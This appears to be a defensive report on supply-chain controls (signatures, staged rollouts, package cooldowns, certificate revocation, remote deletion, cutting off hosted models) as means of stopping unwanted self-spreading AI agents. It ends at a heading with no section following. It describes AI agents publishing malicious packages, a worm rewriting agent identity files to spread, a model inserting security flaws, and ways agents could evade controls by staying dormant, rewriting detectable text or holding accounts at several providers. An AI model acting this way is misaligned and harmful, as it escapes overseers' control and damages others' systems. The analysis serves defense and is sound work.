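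An attestation for a model could record which data and training program produced it, but outsiders would find that record hard to confirm. Rebuilding an ordinary program usually takes minutes or hours, whereas retraining a large model can cost many millions of dollars. Retraining on the same data also usually produces different weights, because of small differences in how processors add numbers. Reproducible builds, which provide the most independent check on ordinary software, are therefore impractical for most large models.

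### Signed agents

Signing is most useful against agents from unknown publishers. A computer that runs only software signed with keys on an approved list would block the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI and most agents that copied themselves from another machine. Phones and some company computers work roughly like this. Developers' computers usually don't, because developers constantly run programs that they or strangers have just written.

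Signatures provide almost no protection when an agent comes through a trusted publisher. The signature is valid whether the publisher deliberately added the agent, an intruder hijacked the release process to add it, or an AI agent with permission to make releases added it.

Signatures also do not show what a model learned in training. The Anthropic model that inserted security flaws could have had a valid signature and an accurate record of its training.

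An unauthorized copy of a model can still have an authentic signature. If a worm copied a signed open-weight model to a thousand servers without changing it, the signature would be valid on every one. Checking only the weights would reveal nothing wrong, because the problem is that the servers' owners didn't agree to the copies.

A signature on an agent framework doesn't cover the agent's identity files, which the worm in the AgentWorm experiment changed in order to spread. The framework could reject any change to the operating instructions that the owner hasn't signed, which would probably block some attacks of this kind. But an agent has to update its memory while it works, so the memory files would have to remain unsigned, or the agent would need a key to sign them. In either case, a worm could put its instructions in the memory files.

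Records of origin are more useful after something has gone wrong. They can help investigators identify which releases a compromised process produced, and so which machines to check, much faster than the victims of the SolarWinds attack could. They are less helpful for establishing who was responsible, because an attestation records the repository and the release process but would look the same whether a maintainer started the release or an agent used the maintainer's account to start it.

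## Staged rollouts and waiting periods

A valid signature can't show that a new version is harmless, so suppliers and users also delay updates. In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small share of machines first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. With a waiting period, the user's tools won't install a version until a set time after it was published. These delays give people a chance to notice a bad update before most machines have it, but they don't help if nobody notices it.

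### Releasing an update in stages

The supplier first sends the update to one group, such as its own staff, volunteers or a random sample of customers. It then watches crash reports, complaints and measurements of how the program behaves. If these look normal for long enough, it moves on to a larger group. Otherwise it pauses or withdraws the release. Microsoft suggests that organizations using its Defender security software put less valuable machines in the earlier groups. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a fault that affects only important servers will show up late.

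Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a fixed seven-day schedule that app developers can use. The new version goes to a random 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. The developer can pause the release for up to 30 days in total. Anyone can still download the new version manually at any time. Few existing users bypass the schedule this way, since nearly all of their updates install automatically, but new customers also get the latest version.

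Google Play has no fixed schedule for staged rollouts. According to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, the developer picks the percentage of users who get the update and must raise it by hand. The developer can also limit the release to certain countries. Halting a rollout stops new devices from getting the update, but devices that already have it keep it until the developer releases a fixed version. An app's first release can't be staged, so a new app that contains an unwanted agent goes to everyone who installs it.

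Staging is optional in both stores, and Apple lets a developer switch to a full release at any time. Staging therefore offers little protection against an intruder who controls the developer's account. It is more useful when an honest developer doesn't know that something is wrong with the release, as at SolarWinds.

A simple formula limits the number of machines exposed:

machines exposed ≤ N × f(T)

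N is the number of machines that have the program, and f(T) is the share that the rollout has reached when the supplier halts it at time T. The number of machines that receive the update is usually lower than the formula predicts, because some machines in each group are switched off or offline. The table applies the formula to a program installed on a million machines. The faster schedule has stages of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, a day apart.

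| Supplier halts the release after | Exposed under the faster schedule | Exposed under Apple's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 hours | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 60 hours | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Two weeks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Staging works very well when somebody finds the problem on the first day, but it doesn't help if finding it takes two weeks. Five of the six vendor and open-source compromises described earlier went undiscovered for at least four weeks, and the one at SolarWinds for about eight months. Under either schedule, the compromised update would have reached every machine long before then.

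### Faults that a small group misses

A supplier could respond by keeping the first group small for longer. But a small group may contain no machine on which the problem shows. If each machine has a probability p of revealing the fault, and the group has n machines, then

probability of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an update first goes to 10,000 machines, a fault that shows up on one machine in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one report. For a fault that shows up on one in a million, the chance is only 1%. Expanding the group to 100,000 machines raises that to about 10%, and expanding it to a million raises it to 63%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of at least one report takes about 3 ÷ p machines, where p is the fraction of machines on which the fault shows up. That works out to 30,000 machines for the first fault and three million for the second.

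These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that one report is enough. Large suppliers receive many crash reports and complaints that have nothing to do with the latest update, and somebody has to pick out the relevant one. In the CCleaner case, Morphisec took three weeks to start investigating attacks that its product had already blocked.

The CCleaner attack also shows how targeted malware can go undetected in the first group of a staged rollout. The second malicious program reached only 40 machines. If the update had gone first to a random 1% of users, or 22,700 machines, that group would have had about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 40, and the owners of the affected machines would still have had to notice something.

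How well staging works against an unwanted agent depends a lot on where the agent's model runs. An agent that runs its own weights on ordinary laptops would probably be noticed in the first group because of the load it would put on the machines. An agent that calls a hosted model would be harder to notice, because it uses little of the machine's computing power and wouldn't cause crash reports, which suppliers watch most closely.

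### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that many large organizations use to detect intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes.

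That was fast compared with the compromises described earlier, but much too slow for an update sent to everyone at once. Microsoft estimates in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organizations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it, but didn't repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online.

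The cause was a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part was written to take 21 inputs, while another supplied only 20. Neither the company's tests nor the first four updates of this type used the 21st input, so the mismatch did no harm for months. The July 19 update did use it, and Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the update because it was also written for 21 inputs.

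CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for Falcon's code. New versions went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed the July 19 update as configuration data, which it sent to all customers at once. It releases such updates 10 to 12 times a day to keep up with new threats, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

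CrowdStrike's update was close to an ideal case for staging because its fault was so obvious. A first group of even a hundred machines would probably have revealed it within minutes. If the company had started with 1% of its customers and taken the same 78 minutes to respond, it would have crashed roughly 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike now releases configuration data updates in stages, pausing after each stage to collect measurements, and tests every update individually. Its *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or lock a machine to one version of the configuration data. The company's Falcon software can also detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode.

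Under *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft requires security vendors in its program to release security updates to one group after another and monitor the effects.

A vendor that stages updates to an AI agent's framework but sends new instructions to every user at once takes much the same risk as CrowdStrike did when it staged updates to its code but not to its configuration data.

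### Waiting periods in package tools

Package registries mostly don't stage releases. Once a developer publishes a new version on npm or PyPI, anyone can install it within seconds or minutes, and automated tools often do. Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions, and since 2025 many package tools have added a setting for this. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), which compares the tools, the setting has at least fourteen names.

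| Tool | Default wait | What can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer | 1 day | Packages the user exempts |
| npm's own installer | None, but users can set one | Packages the user exempts |
| Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies | 3 days | Security updates |
| Snyk, a commercial security tool that also proposes updates | 21 days, which users can't change | Not stated |
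| VS Code, for automatic updates to its extensions | 2 hours | Manual updates, new installations and certain trusted publishers |

A one-day waiting period would have kept out both the tampered Cline release, which was the newest version for only about eight hours, and the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI.

Whether a waiting period is on by default matters because most people never change the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026, when its waiting period was still optional. Only 135, about 9%, adopted it. Most projects that set a general delay chose seven days. Where the researchers could tell why a project had adopted the waiting period, the reason was nearly always security, and an automated checking tool had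 often recommended it.

In July 2026, GitHub made the three-day wait the default for all Dependabot users, according to its announcement, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Kochan, who maintains pnpm, describes a similar change to it in *pnpm 11.0*. npm's installer has had the option since February 2026, but it is off by default, according to Stephane Robert's blog.

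pnpm's default is also weaker than it looks. The release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3* explain that if pnpm selects a version that is too new, it normally adds that version to the list of exceptions and continues with the installation. Users who want it to refuse have to switch on a stricter mode.

VS Code's two-hour delay has a different weakness, which is that extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip it. These companies probably protect their accounts better than most publishers do, but intruders have reached one of them through a package.

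OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious TanStack packages infected two employees' computers in May. After an attack on axios, another widely used npm package, at the end of March, OpenAI had sped up work on several defenses, including waiting periods. But it was introducing them in phases, and the two computers didn't yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The malware stole a small number of credentials from internal code repositories, and the company replaced its code-signing certificates as a precaution.

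OpenAI had good reason to introduce the settings gradually, because a bad configuration can stop developers from working. But a staged rollout of a defense leaves later groups unprotected until it reaches them. In this case, about six weeks passed between the two attacks.

### How soon people find malicious releases

The case for waiting rests on evidence that malicious packages usually don't last long. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), William Woodruff argued that most attackers have only a few hours before somebody spots the package and the registry removes it. Eight of the ten attacks he looked at lasted less than a week.

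GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, which found that a waiting period could have filtered out most of them. In one of the incidents, in September 2025, an attacker tricked a maintainer into giving up his credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages. Together these packages had more than two billion downloads a week, and the malicious versions were available for about two hours.

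A malicious update can do serious harm within a few hours. *Dependency cooldowns* describes an attack in August 2025 on Nx, a popular tool for building software. The attacker published the malicious packages at 22:32 UTC, and npm learned of them at 02:44 the next day and removed them within an hour. In that time, thousands of developers had passwords and keys stolen.

These lists include only attacks that somebody found, and they favor popular packages, which security companies watch most closely. They are also short. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, with 41 malicious releases in total. It takes the removal times from advisories and post-mortems because the registries no longer offer the releases. A malicious version of an obscure package might easily remain available longer than these figures suggest.

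Waiting also does little against patient attackers. The backdoor in XZ Utils went unnoticed for five weeks, so a developer who waited seven days would still have installed it. GitHub acknowledges the same limit for dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems. An agent hidden in an update would probably be noticed within hours, as registry worms are, if it immediately installed other programs and contacted strange servers, but one that did nothing unusual for a month would outlast every waiting period in the table.

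Accidental security flaws take even longer to become public. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) finds that the median time between the release of a vulnerable npm package and the publication of the vulnerability is about 71 months. Nobody can delay updates that long, so a waiting period is useful against deliberate attacks but not against accidental flaws.

### Delayed security fixes

Waiting delays urgent fixes. A user who refuses every version less than a week old stays exposed for a week after the fix for a serious flaw comes out, and attackers may learn from the fix where the flaw is.

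Most tools try to avoid this by exempting security fixes. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and pnpm's audit command adds them to the list of exceptions. The installer in npm version 12 warns users when a waiting period has blocked a fix, and they can then exempt the package. Hex, a package tool for the programming language Elixir, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has a known security problem.

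However, Dependabot's exemption works only in projects that have switched on security updates, as GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* points out. It also requires a published advisory, so a publisher cannot skip the wait just by calling a release urgent. But developers sometimes release a fix well before anyone publishes an advisory.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) suggests that this gap matters. It finds that projects in Maven, the main registry for Java, adopted fixed versions fastest through Dependabot's ordinary version updates, which appeared as soon as a new version came out. Security updates have to wait for the advisory. The waiting period now delays version updates, the faster route, by three days.

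The same study also found that many projects adopted fixes very late even when they had Dependabot, so proposing a fix three days later would make little difference to them. The delay mainly affects careful teams that install updates promptly, who are also the most likely to make exceptions for urgent fixes.

Some developers avoid the choice between fast and slow updates by pinning, or fixing each dependency at a particular version until they decide to change it. Pinning alone is a poor substitute for a waiting period. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated the practice on npm's historical data and found that pinning a project's direct dependencies left the project with more outdated and vulnerable code. In projects with many dependencies, it even increased the risk of receiving a malicious update, because of how npm chooses versions.

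### Whether somebody else has to be hit first

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises the more basic objection that waiting works only because other people install the new version first, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, the attack would come to light a week later. The author considers this reliance on others neither sustainable nor fair, and adds that even careful users can bypass their own waiting period by accident, for example by installing a single package outside the project where the period is set.

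The strength of this objection depends on who finds malicious packages. If victims find them, people who wait are relying on others being harmed. But in many recent cases, including the Cline release, companies that scan new packages found them first. Scanning doesn't depend on users installing a package, so these companies would find just as many malicious packages if all users waited.

Scanning a whole registry is also practical. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or nearly 2,500 a day. Each day, it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms, few enough for one person to check. These figures don't show how many malicious packages the detector missed. Scanning can also be risky, as it was for the security company that ran Mythos 5's package.

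The objection is stronger for attacks that scanners miss. If the engineer who found the XZ Utils backdoor had waited for the stable version of Linux, he might have found it too late. Differences in how long people wait help, because they create a rough staged rollout without anyone organizing it. Those who wait a day test updates for those who wait three, and both groups test them for those who wait a week.

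With a worm, waiting also protects other people, because a developer who never installs the infected version can't pass it on. Suppose that each infected publisher would normally infect three others, and that 70% of publishers wait longer than the malicious versions stay up. Each infected publisher then infects only 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak shrinks. These numbers are only illustrative, but a worm can die out well before everyone has a waiting period. In this case, the people who don't wait are the free riders, since they benefit from others' waiting.

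### Holding releases at the registry

The free-rider essay argues that registries should impose the waiting period themselves, by holding each new version in a queue where scanners and volunteers could examine it before the public could install it. This would protect everyone, including people who had never heard of waiting periods. Debian already does something similar, normally keeping new versions in its unstable edition for 2 to 10 days before moving them to the testing edition.

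npm introduced a much shorter hold in 2026. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced in July that npm would scan every new version before anyone could install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, and sometimes 15 or more. Depending on the result, npm publishes the version, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Legitimate security tools can look like malware to a scanner, so their maintainers now have to declare what the tools do and why.

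The five-minute scan doesn't catch everything. ChainDrop spread through hundreds of npm packages in early August, about a week after the announcement, though npm may not have been scanning every package by then. The scan was certainly in use by October, but the malicious Tensorlake package still reached the registry that month. Defenders identified that package within a day, so a hold of a day or two would probably have stopped it.

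gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, is testing a hold of that length. Users who choose its delayed address get new versions only after 48 hours, without changing anything in their own tools. npm's staged publishing, which requires a maintainer's approval, can also hold a release for longer. Since September, maintainers can't approve a version until the malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends approving releases from a trusted device, which would make it harder for an agent on the maintainer's work computer to approve its own release.

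A compulsory hold of several days would again delay urgent fixes, this time for everyone, so someone at the registry would have to decide which releases could skip it. Debian has a security team for this, and the essay suggests that commercial publishers could pay for faster reviews. The work would be considerable for npm, which handles far more releases than Debian, and publishers would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary releases as urgent.

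Even a short queue would let the registry notify a project's maintainers of a release before the public received it, which waiting on the user's side does not. Such a notice could have allowed Cline's maintainers to stop version 2.3.0 while it was in the queue. It would also help a team whose AI agent had published something on its own, provided the notice went to a person and not to the agent.

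## Revocation and removal after release

Scans, signatures and waiting periods work best before a bad update reaches many users. After that, defenders can block the publisher from releasing anything more, revoke trust in its signature, or withdraw the release. Sometimes they can also delete the copies on people's machines or, if the update contains an AI agent that calls a hosted model, cut off the agent's access to the model. The times in the table are rough estimates, measured from when somebody first recognizes the problem.

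| Item | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What this reaches | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's token | The publisher or the registry | Minutes | Future releases made with that token | Every existing release and installed copy |
| Signing certificate | The certificate authority, or Apple for Mac apps | Often weeks | Copies on machines that check for revocation | Copies on offline machines, and some files signed earlier |
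| Release in a registry | The registry, and sometimes the publisher | Minutes to hours | New downloads | Installed copies, and copies on mirrors |
| Installed app | The maker of the phone platform or operating system | Hours to days | Connected devices | Copies on offline devices, and anything the app put elsewhere |
| Account with a hosted model | The model's provider | Seconds, once the provider finds the account | Every agent that uses the account | The agent's files, which work again with another account or model |
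| Published weights | The model hub | Minutes | New downloads from that hub | Every copy that people have downloaded |

### Stolen tokens and bad releases

A publisher can cancel a token in minutes, but it has to pick the right one, and Cline's maintainers picked the wrong one. A registry can delete a malicious release about as quickly. Projects that have recorded that exact version will then fail to download it, which at least alerts their developers. But many companies keep copies of packages on internal mirrors, where the release can stay available until an administrator removes it.

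Some of the worms that spread through npm in 2026 can do damage when a victim cancels a stolen token. The Hacker News reports that the worm in the Tensorlake package could react when a stolen GitHub token is cancelled, probably by destroying data, and that earlier Shai-Hulud waves used the same tactic. The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* quotes a researcher who saw destructive behavior in the TanStack attack, apparently aimed at particular regions.

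With these worms, it is safer to isolate the infected machine and remove the malware, then cancel the stolen tokens from a clean computer, although victims would normally cancel stolen credentials first. OpenAI lists its steps after the TanStack attack in roughly this order, isolating the affected systems and accounts before ending user sessions and replacing credentials. A recent backup that the infected machine can't reach also makes the threat much less serious.

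The attacker can keep using the token during the delay, and the TanStack attacker needed only six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions. The victim's interests may also conflict with everyone else's. A developer who maintains a popular package risks losing files by cancelling the token immediately, but thousands of other people would benefit. A registry could ease this conflict by refusing new releases from the developer's account until the developer's machine is clean.

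### How machines learn that a certificate is no longer trusted

*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) describes two ways certificate authorities announce revocations. An authority can publish a certificate revocation list, which machines periodically download in full. It can also run a server that machines query about individual certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A downloaded list may be out of date. An OCSP query gets a more current answer, but it can reveal whose software someone is using, and it depends on the server working.

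Apple ran into both problems in November 2020, when one of its servers slowed down and many Macs took a long time to open apps. Critics also pointed out that the queries weren't encrypted. Apple promised an encrypted method, better protection against server failures and a way to opt out, all within a year. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *A Short History of Malware Protection in macOS* (2021), none of these was known to have arrived by July 2021.

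Industry rules said to treat a program as unsigned if the machine could not check whether its certificate had been revoked, but Kim and colleagues found that Windows normally ran it without a warning. An offline machine could therefore go on trusting a revoked certificate indefinitely. Connected machines also sometimes failed to complete the check. In a month of tests in 2017, 15 of 131 OCSP servers had problems, as did 13 of the 215 revocation lists the researchers had collected.

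Refusing to run a program when its revocation status can't be checked would be safer against malware, but an outage at one certificate authority could then stop legitimate software on millions of machines. Windows probably makes the better choice for ordinary users by letting the program run. A hospital or power company with isolated computers should instead load revocation lists onto them by hand.

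An operating system's maker can also distribute the revocation in an update. AppleInsider's *Four no more* (2026) reports that Apple used macOS 27.3 to block compromised certificates from the certificate authority eMudhra. The machine then no longer needs to check a server for the revocation, but its owner has to install the update first.

#### Timestamps and revocation dates

Certificates expire, but publishers want their old programs to keep working. They therefore have an independent server add a timestamp, which proves that they signed the file while the certificate was valid. But a timestamp also keeps the signature on malware valid after the certificate expires.

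Revocation doesn't automatically solve this, because the authority must choose a date from which it takes effect:

a timestamped signature stays valid if signing time < effective revocation date

Suppose thieves sign one malicious file on March 12 and another on May 3. If the authority knows only about the second file and sets the revocation date at May 1, machines will still accept the first, even after they receive the revocation.

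Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) proposed hard revocation, in which the certificate authority backdates the revocation to the day it issued the certificate. This invalidates every malicious file signed with the certificate, but also every legitimate one.

#### What studies of Windows software found

Kim and colleagues measured how long certificate authorities took to revoke certificates after antivirus companies first detected malware signed with them. The median delay was 38 days, but a few cases took years, which raised the average to 171 days. Authorities were supposed to act within seven days of an alert, but in many cases they may not have received one. The delay figures exclude certificates that the authorities never revoked.

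Most certificates used to sign malware seem to remain unrevoked. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 11,797 such certificates, of which authorities had revoked 2,072, or about 18%. An earlier study found 24%, but it covered only 111 certificates, so the apparent decline could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues also checked 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malicious files. For 322 of them (24%), the authority had set the revocation date too late, which left the signatures on 2,792 malicious files valid. Authorities had used hard revocation for about 70% of the certificates. Kim and colleagues had found it in only 17% of cases, but their sample included certificates revoked for other reasons. About 40% of Zhao and colleagues' malware files signed with certificates from public authorities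 still passed Microsoft's signature check, even with revocation taken into account.

Some certificates can no longer be revoked, because authorities typically sign revocation notices with the key of an intermediate certificate, and that certificate has expired. One major authority told Zhao and colleagues that it couldn't revoke an abused certificate for this reason, and its rules appear to require it to destroy the expired certificate's key. The researchers call such unrevocable certificates "ghost certificates" and found that 39% of the unrevoked certificates in their data met the conditions. Microsoft and antivirus companies can still block individual malicious files once they find them.

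Revocation also does little against agent frameworks that users install from npm. These usually run inside Node.js, a general program for running JavaScript, so the operating system checks the signature on Node.js rather than one from the agent's publisher.

### OpenAI's two certificate changes

Legitimate software and malware often carry the same certificate. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of certificates with stolen keys were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft. Revoking such a certificate protects people from the malware but may disable programs they rely on.

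OpenAI faced this choice twice in the spring of 2026. On March 31, an automated process that signed its Mac apps ran a malicious version of axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that the attackers probably didn't get the signing certificate, but the company decided to replace it anyway and revoke the old one on May 8.

The TanStack attack came three days after that deadline. The two infected computers had access to code repositories that contained signing certificates, so on May 13 OpenAI announced that it would replace its certificates again. Users of its Windows and iPhone apps didn't need to do anything, but Mac users had to update.

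With Apple's help, OpenAI immediately stopped new notarizations under the old Mac certificate, but it delayed full revocation until June 12. A fake ChatGPT app signed with the stolen certificate would lack notarization, so a Mac would block it unless the user deliberately overrode the protection. OpenAI also reviewed all past notarizations under its certificates and found nothing unexpected.

The company said it waited because immediate revocation might have stopped genuine apps from opening after a new download or on their first launch, and because a delay let people get the new versions through the apps' built-in updaters.

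OpenAI accepted the risk that some users would override the protection and run a fake app during those 30 days. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found signs of misuse, but misuse can take a long time to find. In Zhao and colleagues' Windows data, malware signed with stolen keys took an average of 66 days to show up as malicious on VirusTotal. A fake version of an app as popular as ChatGPT would probably attract attention faster.

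heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that after the earlier deadline, macOS showed malware warnings to users who hadn't updated their OpenAI apps and moved the apps to the trash. Some users saw the warning right after a restart, without opening the app. The apps were genuine, and many of these users had probably missed OpenAI's notices. They then had to search for a new download, which is when a fake site could most easily fool them. A false malware warning may also make people less likely to believe later warnings.

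OpenAI's delay was probably the right choice, because blocking new notarizations removed most of the danger without disabling anyone's apps. Windows publishers have a harder choice because they have no equivalent of notarization to withdraw. SolarWinds did not revoke the certificate on its tampered updates until March 2021, nearly three months after the backdoor was discovered.

### Deleting software remotely

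Phone platforms can delete apps from people's phones as well as from the store. Google did this in March 2011, after attackers put malware known as DroidDream into dozens of Android apps. Deleting the apps wasn't enough, because the malware had gained deeper access to some phones, so Google also had to send out a program to undo the damage. Steve Jobs confirmed in 2008 that Apple could also disable iPhone apps remotely, though there is no well-known case of Apple doing so.

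Computers have more limited versions of this power. VS Code automatically uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has confirmed as malicious, but not other programs those extensions installed. Apple's *Mac app security enhancements* describes three layers of protection, the last of which removes malware that has already run. Macs check daily for new descriptions of known malware, according to Kandji's *macOS Security Features*.

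In July 2019, Apple also used a silent update to remove a legitimate company's software, a hidden web server that the video-meeting app Zoom had installed on Macs. The server stayed on the Mac after a user deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app. The copies of OpenClaw that remained after Cline's fix similarly outlasted the tampered program that had installed them.

But hardly anyone wanted Zoom's web server, whereas many people want OpenClaw. A copy that somebody installed on purpose can contain the same files as one that arrived in a tampered update. To remove only the unwanted copies, Apple would need to know how each one arrived, or ask the owner.

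Asking users first would also partly answer the objection that companies can misuse remote deletion or make mistakes. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the publisher did not have the rights to sell them. Amazon refunded the customers and later apologized, but the case showed that a company could use remote deletion for reasons unrelated to safety.

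### How police removed Emotet

Emotet was malware that spread mainly through email and then installed other malicious programs, including ransomware. Its operators could send new versions to infected computers, so it had its own update channel. In January 2021, police took control of that channel in an operation involving eight countries, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

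Police replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that the file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but didn't remove other malware that Emotet had installed. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million apparently infected computers over the previous nine and a half months.

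The police file also contained an instruction to uninstall Emotet on April 25, 2021. SecurityWeek reported that roughly one million computers carried it out. This is lower than 1.6 million partly because it counts only computers that were still infected. According to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), the uninstall stopped Emotet from starting but left some files behind, and it was unclear whether American computers were included.

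The police operation against Emotet worked well on existing copies, since police didn't have to contact a million computer owners. But it didn't stop people from building new copies, and Emotet returned in November 2021 when another criminal network began installing it.

#### Whether police may change people's computers

The owners had agreed to neither Emotet nor the police file. In *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021*, a German technology blogger at BornCity asked whether sending out the file counted as computer sabotage under German law, since it changed something on each computer. Other critics argued that Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, had probably exceeded its powers.

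BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* highlights a passage in the US affidavit stressing that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the file. The Department of Justice also said the action was limited to what Emotet's operators had installed and didn't extend to the computer owners' own information.

The best argument for the police is that infected computers harmed other people, and most owners didn't know their computers were infected. Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main, the prosecutors' office that handled the German case, lists courts, hospitals and schools among the victims. Asking every owner first would have taken far too long. But a faulty police file could have damaged a million computers at once, and a government could use the same method for purposes with much less public support.

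US authorities have since used court warrants for similar operations. In January 2025, the Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 American computers by using the malware's own self-delete command.

The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill it sent to parliament in June 2026, would give the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police clearer powers. They could redirect dangerous internet traffic, and could read, delete or change malicious data on computers without telling the owners.

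Under the bill, the Federal Police would need a court order for any operation that might collect data from a private device without the owner's consent, and there would have to be an urgent danger to something important, such as the computers of a large number of people. In an emergency they could act on their own order, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. They would also have to undo their changes afterwards where that was technically possible and compatible with the purpose of the operation.

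The think tank interface criticized an earlier draft for giving several agencies overlapping powers without fixing known weaknesses in how Germany organizes cybersecurity. With overlapping powers, two agencies could act on the same malware network without consulting each other and interfere with each other's work.

The bill doesn't clearly cover unwanted AI agents. Police may delete data that the bill defines mainly as malware, other attack tools and traces of an attack. An agent that breaks into computers would probably qualify, but it is less clear that an ordinary copy of OpenClaw would, even if it arrived without the owner's consent.

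An agent may also lack a central update system that police could take over. If its copies install new versions from a public registry, the registry's operator could help. But if each copy changes its own identity files and takes instructions from nobody, police would have to find another way to reach it.

### Cutting off a hosted model

If an agent calls a provider's model, the provider can stop every copy that uses a given account by cancelling that account, without finding the machines or getting their owners' permission. But if the account belongs to a machine's owner, cancelling it also interrupts the owner's legitimate work.

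A provider could in principle go further and use the model's responses to instruct the agent to uninstall itself. Refusing to answer is much safer, because an uninstall instruction would raise the same legal questions as the Emotet operation, and a mistake could delete a paying customer's software.

The provider first has to recognize the agent. OpenClaw sends its identity files to the model on every turn, so a provider could search them for text known to come from a particular worm, much as email companies search for spam. But an agent could rewrite that text, and a harmless assistant that runs all day may look very similar to an unwanted one.

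An agent with accounts at several companies can survive losing one of them, so a lot depends on whether providers work together. Suppose that an agent has accounts with five providers, and each has an 80% chance of finding it within a week, independently of the others. The probability that all five find it is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so the agent has about a 67% chance of keeping at least one account. If the providers shared what they found and acted on each other's warnings, only one would have to notice the agent. The probability that at least one does is

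1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

These figures are too optimistic, because an agent that can hide from one provider can probably hide from others in the same way. They also depend on every provider cooperating. If one of the five ignores the warnings, the agent can keep its account there even if the other four remove it.

#### Could providers coordinate?

Some cooperation seems likely. Only a few companies offer the most capable models, and none of them benefits much from customers who pay with stolen cards or attack other people's computers. Several leading American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats. They could exchange samples of a worm's text without identifying their customers.

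Even imperfect cooperation could stop many copies, because a copy that arrived in a software update with one built-in key would probably have no second account and no way to pay for one. Server rental companies and payment processors could add obstacles, although cutting off a server would not stop an agent running on somebody's own laptop.

The main argument against relying on providers is that too many companies can offer open-weight models, some in countries whose governments rarely cooperate. A small hosting company may not check its customers carefully, and it earns money from agents that larger companies reject. The agents that survive would tend to be those that had arranged a second provider or could find one, so the next round of cancellations would be less effective.

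Close cooperation between providers also has drawbacks for ordinary customers. Providers would have to examine more of what people send to their models, and some business customers pay for contracts that limit such monitoring. If providers shared a blocklist, one company's mistake could exclude someone from every major provider, with no obvious place to appeal. Competition authorities might object if large companies jointly decided who may use AI models.

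Sharing information about specific worms while letting each company decide what to do about its own accounts would avoid the worst of these problems. This approach would probably work well against an early outbreak that used one or two hosted models, but it would do much less against agents that had already moved to open weights on hardware they controlled or could rent cheaply.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

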